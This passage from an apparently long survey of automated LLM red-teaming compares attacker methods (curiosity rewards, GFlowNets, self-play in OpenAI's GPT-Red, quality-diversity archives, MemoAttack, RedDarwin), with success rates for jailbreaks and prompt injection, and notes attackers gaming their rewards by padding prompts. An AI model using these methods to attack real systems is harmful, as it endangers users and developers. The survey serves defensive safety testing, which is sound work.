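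In tests by Hong and colleagues, this approach produced more varied attacks than ordinary reinforcement learning, with equal or higher success rates. Increasing randomness alone helped much less. They conclude that exploration works better with a memory of past attempts. That complicates the case for fresh search, because one of its main remedies for repetition is a complete record of old attacks. The attacker uses this record to avoid old attacks, whereas a system like RedCodeAgent uses its record to imitate them.

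The trained attacker, which has only 137 million parameters, also found 196 prompts that drew replies the judge labelled toxic from a Llama 2 model that had produced none on a standard set of prompts. The printed examples are unconvincing. The highest-scoring reply, which the judge rated 94% likely to be toxic, is a polite explanation that a language model can't become a doctor. An attacker that searches for replies the judge labels toxic will find the judge's mistakes as well as the target's.

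### What a novelty reward compares

Hong and colleagues' embedding term can reward a repeated prompt more than a new one, because it adds up a prompt's similarity to every earlier prompt. Suppose an attacker has asked nine questions about tea and one about soap, and each tea question has a similarity of 0.1 to the soap question. An exact copy of the soap question then totals 9 × 0.1 + 1, or 1.9. A new question about hair rinse, with a similarity of 0.3 to each of the ten, totals 3.0. A lower total gives a higher bonus, so the copy gets a higher bonus than the new question.

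Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, look only at the closest earlier attempt:

diversity reward = 1 − highest similarity to any earlier attempt

Under this rule the copy scores 0 and the question about hair rinse scores 0.7. The comparison covers only earlier attempts at the same goal, because Beutel and colleagues get variety between goals by having a language model write a long list of different goals, each with its own test of success. The attacker then makes five attempts at each goal in training and ten in testing, and each attempt after the first has to differ from the ones before.

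Two attacks on different subjects can still use the same trick. Beutel and colleagues therefore remove the directions in the embedding space that the goals occupy before measuring similarity, which leaves mostly style. JailExpert's subtraction has the same purpose. Beutel and colleagues also multiply the parts of the reward instead of adding them. A successful copy then gets 1 × 0 = 0, whereas adding them would give it 1 and so reward copying. They also needed a length penalty, because the attacker learned to pad its prompts with arbitrary text, which made them count as more diverse.

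They tested these attackers on GPT-4 Turbo. In the results below, higher diversity scores mean more varied attacks.

| Attacker | Overall diversity | Diversity of style | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, given one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity reward, after Hong and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Goal-specific rewards, single attempt in training | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
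| Several attempts, rewarded for overall difference | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Several attempts, rewarded for difference in style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

OpenAI, where Beutel's team worked, says automated red-teaming tends either to repeat known strategies or to produce novel attacks that don't work. The top two rows are nearly pure examples, one of each. The attacks in the bottom rows succeed somewhat less often but are much more varied.

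The ASR column overstates how often attacks achieved their assigned goals, because it counts any reply that a general content filter flags. When Beutel and colleagues checked for the assigned goal, the success rate was 15% for the attacker trained on single attempts and 3% for those trained on several. The attackers had mostly learned to set off the filter. A separate experiment used prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the target reads while working for someone else. This experiment measured success only by the goal's own test. Attackers trained on several attempts succeeded 42% of the time, or 35% with the style measure, compared with 2% for the untrained attacker.

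The diversity scores are also somewhat doubtful. Beutel and colleagues read the curiosity attacks and found them fairly uniform, despite their seemingly high scores. Results varied a lot between training runs. The curiosity attacker's 69% is an average of three runs, with a spread of 42 percentage points either way.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Training an attacker as a generative flow network (GFlowNet) makes the probability of each attack proportional to its reward, rather than making the best attack as likely as possible. If asking about tea earns a reward of 0.9 and asking about soap earns 0.8, the attacker should ask about tea 53% of the time and soap 47% of the time. It needs no novelty bonus because the target proportions already include every attack that works.

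Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, trained attackers this way. For an attack with probability p and reward R, training tries to reduce

(log(Z × p / R))²

where Z is a learned estimate of the total reward of all possible attacks. In the example, Z is 1.7. If the attacker asks about tea 80% of the time, Z × p / R is 1.7 × 0.8 / 0.9, or about 1.51, and the squared log is 0.17. Training reduces this by making the tea question less likely, even though it is the more successful of the two. At 53% the ratio is 1, its log is 0, and there is nothing left to correct.

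The reward combines the judge's score with a measure of how natural the prompt is, and each has an exponent that controls how strongly it counts. Raising the judge's scores to the tenth power would move the split between tea and soap from 53–47 to about 76–24. Lee and colleagues found the balance hard to set, especially on safety-trained targets, where few prompts earn much reward. They therefore added a second stage, in which they went back to the untrained attacker and trained it to imitate all the successful prompts from the first stage equally.

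On Gemma 2B, a small Google model from 2024, the first stage alone succeeded 12% of the time and the two stages together succeeded 85% of the time. An attacker with a novelty reward found no successful attacks. Plain reinforcement learning reached 98%, but it produced almost the same prompt every time. Lee and colleagues tried its attacks on ten other models, and the attacks failed completely on nine. The two-stage attacker's prompts succeeded between 23% and 77% of the time on the same ten. This is good evidence that an attacker can score very well while finding only a weakness peculiar to one target.

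The second stage is a form of reuse, since the attacker learns from stored successes. Lee and colleagues took this further by rescoring the prompts they had saved from Gemma against a new target and retraining on the best of them. The adapted attacker did better than the original on the new target, and they could skip the slow first stage. On one target, the first stage had taken almost 42 hours and the second had taken two.

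GFlowNets haven't solved exploration. An attacker has to find an attack before it can give that attack its proper share, which *DiveR-CT* (2024) calls a "chicken and egg" dilemma. *DiveR-CT* also criticizes novelty rewards based on past prompts because they encourage diversity at first but work less well as training goes on. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) adds that GFlowNet training is unstable and can collapse onto a few attacks, particularly when the judge's scores are noisy. Its version compares attacks in pairs. If every attack's probability p is its reward R divided by the same Z, the ratio of two probabilities equals the ratio of their rewards, so Z cancels and the attacker no longer has to estimate it.

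### Retraining the target

All of these methods try to move the attacker on from a successful attack while it still works. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) instead stops the attack from working, by training the target at regular intervals to refuse the attacks found so far. It then resets the attacker to its starting weights, which removes any habits from the previous round, and clears its working record, but keeps the successful prompts from every round in a separate store. At the garden center, the attacker might find the tea question in the first round. Once the assistant has learned to refuse it, it earns no reward, and the soap question becomes the easiest way to get one.

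Yun and colleagues introduced the retraining step because they found that attacks still clustered in a few categories of harm, whether the attacker was trained with novelty rewards or as a GFlowNet. For example, the prompts could have very different embeddings even when nearly all of them concerned privacy. Adding the step to a GFlowNet attacker spread its attacks over more categories. This added 78 minutes, or 6%, to about 22.5 hours of training.

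The headline comparison, 0.07% against 31.28%, comes from training one copy of the target on attacks from the plain GFlowNet and another on attacks from Active Attacks, the version with retraining, then swapping the attackers. The plain GFlowNet's attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time on the copy trained with Active Attacks, while Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time on the other copy. The two figures therefore describe different attackers on different targets, not one attacker's improvement. They show that the wider set of attacks covered nearly everything in the narrower one, while the narrower set covered far less of the wider one.

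The targets in the main experiments were small open models with at most seven billion parameters. Diversity rose with each round and leveled off after about five. The method also requires training the target, which outside testers of a commercial model don't have permission to do. And from the second round on, the attacker is testing an altered copy of the target. If training makes the assistant refuse anything about plants, the attacker will miss weaknesses that the original still has. But if it only teaches the assistant to refuse one wording, the attacker can ask another question about tea and earn the full reward.

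### GPT-Red and self-play

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, uses a kind of self-play that trains the attacker and its targets, called defenders, at the same time. Most of the work concerns prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and used about as much computing power as the company uses for reinforcement learning on a recent production model. OpenAI keeps the attacker for internal use.

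One round of self-play works as follows:

1. The system picks a task, a defender, and a place where the attacker may write, such as a single search result.
2. The attacker receives a goal and limited information about the task. It can try out attacks on the defender.
3. It submits a final attack, and the system discards the trials.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, such as changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. These earn nothing.
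5. The defender carries on with its task with the attack in place.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it causes the failure. The defender earns one for resisting and for finishing its original task, since otherwise it could win by refusing to do anything.
7. Training updates both models.

The attacker's success rate falls when the defender learns to resist its current approach and rises again when the attacker finds another. To check whether the attacker was just returning to old attacks as defenders forgot them, Wallace and colleagues pitted attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages. Later attackers did better against nearly all the defenders, early and late. When only the attacker was trained, it became good at beating the defender it had trained against, but it did worse against others and was more likely to settle into a few strategies.

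### Querying the defender

GPT-Red is trained, but it also searches anew for each goal, using a tool for trying out attacks. The attacker writes a draft into a file and sends it to the defender. It gets back the defender's response, feedback from judges, and often the probabilities that the defender assigned to its words. It can then edit the draft or test several variants, much as TAP does, but it chooses how to organize the search.

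To find out whether this helps, Wallace and colleagues compared two ways for an attacker with fixed weights to use the same number of queries. In one, it made independent attempts and kept the best. In the other, it used the tool to make attempts in sequence, seeing the results of earlier ones. As in the garden center example, the attacker had to make the defender break an instruction from its developer. Success rose with more queries in both cases, but sequential refinement did better, and its lead grew with the number of queries.

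This is about the cleanest evidence for adaptive search, because both conditions used the same attacker, defender and budget. Refinement beat resampling, which is a strong baseline. However, the attacker learned only from the goal it was working on. The result therefore supports reading the target's replies, but it isn't evidence against storing lessons for later goals, since neither condition allowed that.

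### One defender or many

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often converged on a narrow class of attacks. If one attack reliably beats the only opponent, the attacker gains nothing by learning another. To fix this, Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against many defenders, including some that were very robust to different kinds of attack, so that no single approach worked on all of them. The attacker then had to probe each defender to find that defender's weak points.

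In one experiment, an early version of the attacker trained against nine fixed defenders. The attacks it found against one defender often failed against the other eight. This shows that the attacker was fitting its attacks to its opponents, which a store of old successes can't do without further search. It is less clear how many different weaknesses the attacker found, because it could have used one specialized attack per defender and repeated it every time that defender came up.

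Wallace and colleagues also say that GPT-Red's attempts are very diverse within a single environment, where the goal and defender stay the same. Their evidence is "qualitative inspection", meaning that they read the attacks and judged them varied. This has some value, since Beutel and colleagues' experience with the curiosity attacks shows that reading can catch sameness that a score misses. But it provides no figure to compare with another attacker's, or with GPT-Red's own at an earlier stage.

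### Human attackers and later models

To compare AI attackers with people, Wallace and colleagues used scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest held in late 2025. They replaced the human contestants' attacks with new ones written by AI attackers and tested these on GPT-5.1. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%.

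Training doesn't explain all of that gap. GPT-5.5 had no special training as an attacker, yet it roughly matched the humans when it wrote an attack without querying the defender. With the query tool it did considerably better, though not as well as GPT-Red. GPT-Red had also trained against OpenAI's past models up to GPT-5.5, so its training may have included the model used in the test. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, because people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it misses.

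GPT-Red has since found at least one failure that OpenAI disclosed separately. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that the company announced in September that GPT-Red had found injections that agents in a simulation copied into their own emails and files, much as a computer worm spreads. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation.

The contest also shows how a fixed set of attacks goes out of date. GPT-5.6, which trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted every human attack from the contest; the one recorded success was a grading error. A test using only those attacks would find no weaknesses in the model. When GPT-Red attacked it in the same kind of scenario, the ASR was below 4%, which is very low but suggests that a few attacks still got through.

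That low figure also has a problem, because GPT-Red, the attacker in the test, had supplied attacks for GPT-5.6's training. GPT-5.6 may have learned the patterns in GPT-Red's attacks, just as a model can learn those in a fixed list. Wallace and colleagues partly guard against this by training GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and testing it on the stronger half, and by excluding some datasets and all agentic coding from its training. Its resistance rate on these tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%. An attacker with a different training history would be a better check.

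### Ten data-theft tasks

In the last experiment, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each attacked a coding agent that ran on GPT-5.4 mini. They had to make the agent leak data in ten tasks, none of them from GPT-Red's training. Each attacker had three independent runs. To account for token use, Wallace and colleagues plotted the number of tasks solved against the number of tokens the attacker had used. Both attackers made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks that worked.

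Both attackers used a harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) that let them move among the ten tasks, choose which to try next, and carry lessons from one to another, so neither met the definition of fresh search. A lesson from an easy task may have helped GPT-Red with a hard one. But because both attackers could carry lessons, the gap between them reflects GPT-Red's training, including how well it had learned to use such lessons. Measuring how much the lessons contributed would require another run in which GPT-Red started each task with nothing from the others.

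## The case for combining memory and search

An attacker can alter an old attack as well as repeat it or start from nothing. After the garden center's assistant has learned to refuse the tea question, the same idea of asking about something people make from the plant may still produce a question that works, such as one about soap. *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that when a published attack stops working, its mechanism, the part of the procedure that made it effective, can still be useful. On this view, stored attacks are starting points for search, and the attacker has to decide when to reuse one unchanged, when to alter it and when to invent something else.

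### A grid of attacks

Quality-diversity search keeps the best solution it finds in each of many categories, instead of only the best overall. A common version is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015. It stores solutions in a grid called an archive, where each axis is a feature the designers want to vary. In this small archive for the garden center, the rows are kinds of failure, the columns are forms of message, and the numbers are a judge's scores out of 10.

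| | Question | Quiz | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant names a banned plant | 10 | 4 | empty |
| Assistant quotes a wrong price | 3 | empty | 6 |

After some initial solutions have gone into the grid, the algorithm, which *RainbowPlus* (2025) sets out in a few lines, repeats four steps:

1. Pick a stored attack at random as the parent.
2. Mutate it, which means changing it to make a child.
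3. Score the child and work out which cell it belongs in.
4. Keep the child if that cell is empty or if it beats the attack already there.

Suppose the parent is the tea question, which scored 10, and the child turns it into a quiz that scores 7. The child replaces the quiz that scored 4. A search that ranked all attacks together would put the child below its parent and might drop it, but here the two are in different cells, so their scores are never compared. The next mutation might turn the plant quiz into a quiz about prices. Even if this scores only 2, it goes into the empty cell, where it can become the parent of a better attack.

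Coverage is the share of cells that contain an attack, and these two steps raise it from four of the six cells to five. The QD-score (quality-diversity score) is the sum of all scores in the grid, and it rises from 23 to 28.

### Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied this method to attacks on LLMs. Their main archive had 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. They expected that an attack for one kind of risk would often work for another after small changes, so each stored attack could be a starting point for finding others.

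Rainbow Teaming picks the destination cell before it writes the child, and it favors cells whose current attacks are weak, which saves effort on cells that already have a good one. Because the cell is chosen first, no classifier has to sort the children into cells, but nothing checks that a child uses the style of its cell. The judge compares the target's responses to the child and to the cell's current attack, and picks the more harmful response. Samvelyan and colleagues prefer this to scoring because a numerical scale has a maximum, and once an attack reaches it, no child can score higher.

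The most direct test of the stepping-stone idea used a harmless task, finding trivia questions that a small model answers wrongly. One version of the system used the archive, and the other wrote every question from scratch. The version with the archive filled 97% of the cells, though the version without it still filled 90%. The archive version's questions were also more effective on average (0.91 against 0.79) and overlapped less in wording. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of a store, and it suggests that stored attacks can help even when the aim is variety. In the safety tests, the full system also beat a version that altered attacks only within their own cells, so moving ideas between categories seems to help too.

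A full grid can still contain many near-copies of one attack. Rainbow Teaming therefore discards a child prompt whose wording is too similar to its parent's. Removing this filter raised the share of archived prompts that succeeded against the target from 92% to 99%, but it also raised a measure of overlapping wording from 0.42 to 0.79 because the system reused effective prompts across cells. The filter compares a child only with its parent, so it can't catch near-copies with different parents.

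Each cell stores only its current attack, so the system loses the record of how it arrived at that attack. *Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) added a short memory to each cell, holding its last three successful mutations and a written critique of each. The model that writes the cell's next attack reads these first. Against Llama 2 7B, the share of archived prompts that succeeded rose from 54% to 74%, and the successes were spread more evenly across risk categories. More than half of the improvement came from two of the 11 categories.

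Toh and colleagues also tried other memory sizes. After 1,000 rounds, the success rate was 62% with two entries per cell, 65% with three and 49% with four. They conclude that a larger memory isn't necessarily better, though the 16-point drop from three entries to four may be partly noise. The experiment also can't separate the value of the old prompts from that of the critiques, since Rainbow Teaming had neither. The 54% baseline is far below the 92% that Samvelyan and colleagues reported on the same target. Toh and colleagues couldn't reproduce that result, mainly, they think, because they used a much smaller model to write the attacks. The memory may have helped more because that model was weak.

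### Training attackers with an archive

Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming produce collections of prompts. The system that Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, describe also produces trained attackers, which can write new attacks for any cell on request. Its grid has 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, for 154 cells. During reinforcement learning, the attacker receives a cell and writes an attack for it. The reward is

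probability of the right risk × probability of the right style × harm score

where other models supply all three numbers. Suppose an attack has a harm score of 0.9 and a 0.8 probability of being in the right risk category, but only a 0.1 probability of being in the right style. Its reward is 0.072. A less harmful attack that fits the cell better, with values of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, earns 0.432. The attacker therefore can't do well by writing its favorite attack whatever the cell.

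Each cell of the archive holds several old attacks, and about half of the training steps use these instead of new ones. Each type of attack has its own space, so one successful type can't crowd out the rest, as it can in an ordinary store that keeps the highest-scoring attacks. The system also trains four attackers and divides the styles among them. Every 400 steps, it reassigns the styles by giving each attacker in turn the remaining style that attacker produces most often.

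On three open models from 2024, the trained attackers covered 96% to 98% of the cells. An attacker trained as a GFlowNet covered 74% to 80%, Ruby Teaming 54% to 82% and Rainbow Teaming 40% to 66%. However, the last two, which collect prompts, started from raw benchmark prompts, while the trained attackers started from examples that PAIR had improved. After learning to imitate these examples for a requested cell, but before any reinforcement learning, an attacker covered 75% to 83%. So better starting examples and requesting a cell together explain much of the trained attackers' lead over the prompt-collecting methods.

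The comparison with the GFlowNet is also uneven because only Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming trained with a reward based on the categories later used to measure coverage. When Wang and colleagues relabeled the attack styles with a different judge, their method still led, so one judge's quirks probably don't explain the result. But the new judge used the same list of styles, and they acknowledge that a different list could change the scores. Coverage also counts weak attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average harm score in the filled cells was about 0.69 out of 1.

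### How MemoAttack chooses what to do

A grid needs categories that someone has chosen in advance. MemoAttack, which Zhang and colleagues described in May 2026, builds its own list of strategies instead. It begins without a memory and searches until it has achieved 50 goals. From these searches it keeps each step that made enough progress, which it measures as

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

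MemoAttack keeps steps that close at least 15% of the gap to a full score, but only if the attacker went on to achieve the goal. A move from 0.4 to 0.55 closes 25% of the gap, and so does a move from 0.8 to 0.85. A model then turns the kept steps into named strategies, each with a rationale, advice on when to use it and examples.

From then on, each of MemoAttack's three modes (reuse, mutate and invent) has a score at every step, and a mode's chance of selection is

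e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over the three modes

The base scores are 1.00 for reuse, 0.85 for mutation and 0.80 for invention, which gives chances of 37%, 32% and 31%. Bonuses shift these chances when the store has few active strategies, the current attempt scores poorly, or progress has stalled.

| Mode | Share of steps | Steps that achieved the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 29% | 28% |
| Mutate | 36% | 14% |
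| Invent | 35% | 10% |

These figures come from a log covering 232 goals. They don't show that reuse is the best choice, because MemoAttack favors invention when the known strategies fit badly, which gives invention harder cases. New strategies can also lead to later successes. The log credits a strategy with a success 294 times. Mutated strategies received 156 of these credits, those from the initial search 79 and invented ones 59. This is good evidence that altering stored attacks is worthwhile. But 169 of the credits went to one original strategy and its descendants, so mutation often meant developing an idea that already worked.

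MemoAttack limits the size of its store by giving every strategy one of four states:

- **Candidate.** The strategy is new and on probation. The attacker can try it but can't yet use it as a parent.
- **Active.** It has shown enough success or progress to join the main pool.
- **Retired.** Its results have declined, and the attacker tries it only occasionally.
- **Eliminated.** It failed probation or kept doing badly after retirement, and the attacker can no longer select it.

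A retired strategy can become active again if new evidence supports it. This would be useful if an update to the garden center's assistant brought back an old weakness. In the log, 80 candidates became active and 354 were rejected.

The system also merges a new strategy into an existing active or candidate one if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is at least 0.92. Without this merging, a strategy with 18 successes in 30 trials could instead be stored as ten near-copies with three trials each, too few to judge any of them.

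### Proven and barely tested strategies

Suppose strategy A has worked in 18 of 30 trials and strategy B in one of two. A has the better record, but B has had so few trials that it might be much better. Thompson sampling gives B some chances without abandoning A. It keeps a probability distribution over each strategy's possible success rates, draws one value at random from each distribution, and picks the strategy with the highest draw.

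These are Beta distributions, which have two parameters. A new strategy starts at Beta(1, 1), where every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Each success adds 1 to the first parameter, and each failure adds 1 to the second. The distribution's average is the first parameter divided by the sum of both.

| | Record | Distribution | Average | Range containing 95% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
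| A | 18 of 30 | Beta(19, 13) | 59% | about 42% to 75% |
| B | 1 of 2 | Beta(2, 2) | 50% | about 9% to 91% |

An attacker that always picked the higher average would choose A, and B would not get a third trial unless A's record got worse. With Thompson sampling, B wins whenever its draw is higher. The chance that B's draw exceeds a given value x is 1 − 3x² + 2x³. Averaging this over A's distribution gives

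1 − 3 × 0.360 + 2 × 0.222 ≈ 0.36

where 0.360 and 0.222 are the averages of x² and x³. So the attacker tries B about 36% of the time.

B's chance of selection soon reflects the results of the extra trials. If B fails four more times, it has one success in six trials and its chance of selection falls to about 3%. Four more successes would instead bring its record to five in six and raise that chance to about 82%. Exploration therefore concentrates on strategies that might still be the best.

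MemoAttack makes two draws for each strategy, one for making progress and one for achieving the goal, because some strategies get past a refusal without achieving the goal. It adds the draws with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, then adjusts the total for the strategy's similarity to the current goal, its recent results and how heavily the attacker has already used it. A mutated strategy inherits a reduced share of its parent's record for these draws, but its own record starts from zero, so its parent's successes don't count towards leaving probation.

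The Beta calculation treats each strategy's success rate as fixed. If the developer retrains the assistant, A's 18 successes may reflect a weakness that no longer exists, and it could take many failures to outweigh them. The adjustment for recent results and the retired state both reduce this problem. Zhang and colleagues set the weights and thresholds before their main tests and didn't study the effect of other values. In those tests, MemoAttack did worse without its memory, and also when it could only reuse strategies.

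### Breeding attack programs

MemoAttack stores strategies as descriptions, whereas RedDarwin, from October 2026, stores programs. It starts with 47 published attack methods, each converted into code that an agent can run and edit. Because a program contains the whole procedure, RedDarwin can change how an attack searches or responds to the target as well as what it writes. It has three ways of making a new program:

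- **Revision** keeps a program's central mechanism and changes the parts that seem to have caused failures.
- **Combination** builds one procedure from parts of two programs, so that a mechanism from one can change how the other works.
- **Discovery** proposes a new program without an assigned parent.

An agent writes each candidate, runs it on 50 goals against four targets, reads the full logs and improves the code. Under the stated rule, a candidate joins the store only if its average attack success rate beats that of the program it came from, its two parents if it has two, or related programs if it is a discovery. The logs of rejected candidates remain available, so later attempts can learn from them.

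For combination, RedDarwin doesn't select parents by how well they perform themselves. A program that often fails may contain one very useful part, and its own ASR won't reveal this. RedDarwin instead gives each program the distribution

Beta(1 + sum of its offspring's ASRs, 1 + sum of its offspring's failure rates)

and uses Thompson sampling to choose pairs. One program in the experiment had an ASR of only 36.5%, but its two offspring reached 82.5% and 100%. Its distribution is Beta(2.825, 1.175), with an average of 71%. A program with an ASR of 90% whose two offspring reached only 40% and 50% would have an average of 47.5%, so the weaker program would usually be the preferred parent.

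The weak program may not deserve all this credit, because each offspring counts equally for both parents. The other parent of the 100% program was also used in six more combinations, with ASRs from 90.5% to 97%, so it may have been responsible for most of the success. The 82.5% program is better evidence that the weak program contributed, since its other parent reached only 62% alone.

The weak program also shouldn't have been available as a parent under the stated rule. Its ASR was 24 percentage points below its better parent's, yet RedDarwin used it in two later rounds. The example supports Ma and colleagues' case for judging parents by their offspring, but it counts against their entry test, which would have discarded the program before it produced any.

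### Learning which ingredients to combine

An attacker can also search over combinations of material that other people collected. A public dataset from an earlier project, WildTeaming, contains about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 tactics. WildTeaming picks a request and some tactics at random and prompts a model to write an attack that uses them. With one tactic per attack there are about 672 million combinations, and with two there are more than eight trillion.

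*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Capital One that replaces the random choice with a learned one. In each trial, the system draws 500 combinations at random, and a small neural network estimates how likely each is to succeed and how uncertain that estimate is. The system picks one using Thompson sampling, and a model writes the attack. A judge then evaluates the result, and the system updates the network with the judge's verdict.

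MemoAttack can keep a separate record for each strategy, but that is impossible for a system with 672 million combinations of ingredients and 10,000 trials. That system's network instead learns from embeddings of the ingredients, so a success with one combination raises its estimates for similar ones. The system also blocks any combination that has already succeeded, so it must apply what it has learned to new ones.

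One setting controls how much the system explores. The results below are for Llama 3 70B, a Meta model from 2024, over 10,000 trials. Higher similarity means the successful attacks were more alike.

| Method | Successful attacks | Different requests among them | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 876 | 864 | 0.262 |
| Learned choice, more exploration | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.265 |
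| Learned choice, less exploration | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.352 |

With less exploration, the system had nearly three times as many successes but covered fewer different requests. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports that the system more than doubled the success rate of random choice on all three targets, but it did so only in the setting with less exploration. The setting with more exploration is arguably better for a developer who wants breadth, because it found more kinds of request that worked without making the attacks noticeably more alike.

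The learned preferences also transferred between models to some extent. A network trained with less exploration on a smaller model, Mistral 7B, reached an ASR of 25.4% on Llama 3 70B without further training. Choosing at random reached 8.8%, and a network trained on Llama 3 70B itself reached 45.0%. Past experience was a useful starting point here, but it didn't replace learning about the target.

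This system can find new combinations of the tactics on its list, but it can't add new tactics to the list. Zymet and colleagues indirectly acknowledge this limitation when they say that systems such as AutoDAN-Turbo are valuable because they can learn tactics from scratch.

### Inventing with the library in view

RedDarwin's discovery agent has no assigned parent program, but its context includes the current programs and evidence from past attempts. Ma and colleagues include these because they show which mechanisms the system has already explored and where a different approach might help. Discovery therefore isn't fresh search as defined earlier, because the agent has access to what the system learned from other goals. After reading dozens of attack programs, the agent might combine parts of several without anyone recording them as parents.

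Memory also affects invention in MemoAttack. The system is more likely to invent a new strategy when its active store is small, and it compares each invention with the existing strategies before accepting it as new. This comparison catches close paraphrases but could miss an old mechanism described in different words.

Seeing the library could help or hurt the inventor. An inventor shown the tea question can avoid repeating it, much as Hong and colleagues' attacker used its record of old prompts to move away from them. But the same example could also keep it writing questions about things people make from plants. Rainbow Teaming's trivia experiment is mildly reassuring, since the version that built on stored questions produced more varied ones than the version that started from scratch. However, the experiment searched within categories fixed in advance, so it provides little evidence about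 inventing a kind of attack that nobody has listed.

Even with the library hidden, invention wouldn't be fully independent of published attacks, because a language model has probably read about many of them in training, and RedDarwin's 47 starting methods all come from published work. Having the same agent propose attacks with and without the library, on the same budget, would still show how much the library contributes. Reviewers who didn't know which condition produced each attack could check whether its mechanism was already in the library. Neither RedDarwin's tests nor MemoAttack's include this comparison, so the label "invented" identifies which mode produced an attack, but not whether the idea was new.

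## Does memory save effort or reach more failures?

Suppose the garden center's attacker needs 30 attempts to get the assistant to say "chamomile", or five if it can consult stored attacks. The memory saves 25 attempts, but the developer finds the same weakness either way. If instead the attacker could not get the word without its memory, however many attempts it made, the memory reveals a weakness that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Saving effort and reaching more failures are separate claims, but a higher ASR can look like evidence for both.

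Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering To Forget*, draw a similar distinction for case-based systems between performance (how quickly a system solves problems) and competence (the range of problems it can solve). A system that can only adapt old cases depends on them for all its competence, but one that can also solve problems from scratch would only become slower if it lost them all.

Most red-teaming agents can work from scratch, since a language model can write an attack without seeing an example. This suggests that their memories mainly save effort, provided that an agent working from scratch would eventually find a successful attack. A program that tries every possible sequence of actions would eventually find one, but a language model may keep returning to the same few ideas until its budget runs out.

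### Changing an old plan or making a new one

Researchers in automated planning had much the same debate in the 1990s. A planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, such as a stack of blocks in a particular order. Some experiments had found that adapting an old plan to a similar goal was easier than making a new one. *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* (Nebel and Koehler, 1995) proved that reuse isn't guaranteed to save effort in the worst case, even when the old and new goals differ by a single condition.

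Reuse can be harder than planning from scratch if the planner has to keep as much of the old plan as possible, because it must find a plan that works and also make sure that no other working plan keeps more of the old one. For some kinds of problem, a computer can quickly decide whether any plan exists, but no known method is always quick at this kind of reuse.

The planner also has to choose an old plan to start from, and finding the best match can be very hard. In one of Nebel and Koehler's experiments, a planner called SPA had to build a stack of eight blocks. When the old problem closely resembled the new one, changing the old plan never took longer than making a new one. When the problems were less similar, it sometimes took more than five times as long. Another planner, MRL, saved time by reusing plans for handling email but always lost time by reusing plans for stacking blocks. Because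 blocks are all alike, an old problem could be matched to a new one in many ways, and MRL spent a lot of time on this step. These experiments were small, and the one with SPA deliberately used a slow, general-purpose matching method, so they show what can go wrong rather than what usually happens.

Red-teaming agents may still save effort by reusing attacks, because they don't try to keep as much of an old attack as possible. They also don't need the best match, since an embedding search only has to find a few cases that are similar enough. But a badly matched attack may take longer to fix than a new one takes to write. And if the target is weak, searching for new attacks may be so quick that memory saves little effort.

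### When a memory costs more than it saves

Consulting a memory also takes time, and that time can grow with the store. Minton discovered this effect, called the utility problem, in the 1980s with PRODIGY/EBL, a planner that learned rules for avoiding dead ends. It had to check all its rules at every step, and as the rules piled up, the checking could take more time than the rules saved.

Francis and Ram (1994), in *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems*, worked out when it occurs. Let C be the number of steps a system needs without a memory and C′ the number it needs with one. If the system consults its memory once per problem, it gains as long as

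cost of one lookup < (C − C′) × cost of one step

If it consults its memory at every step, it pays for C′ lookups, so it gains only if

C′ × cost of one lookup < (C − C′) × cost of one step

If a memory cuts an attack from 40 attempts to 15, a single lookup saves time as long as it takes less time than 25 attempts. With a lookup before each of the 15 attempts, each one has to take less time than 25/15, or about 1.7, attempts. RedCodeAgent consults its memory once per goal, while MemoAttack and AutoDAN-Turbo do so before nearly every attempt. Comparing embeddings is much faster than running a large language model, so slow lookups are unlikely to be the main problem for any of them. A bad suggestion loses more time because it can waste a whole attempt.

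One remedy is to delete entries that don't earn their keep. Minton's measure of an entry's value was

utility = frequency of use × average saving − cost of matching

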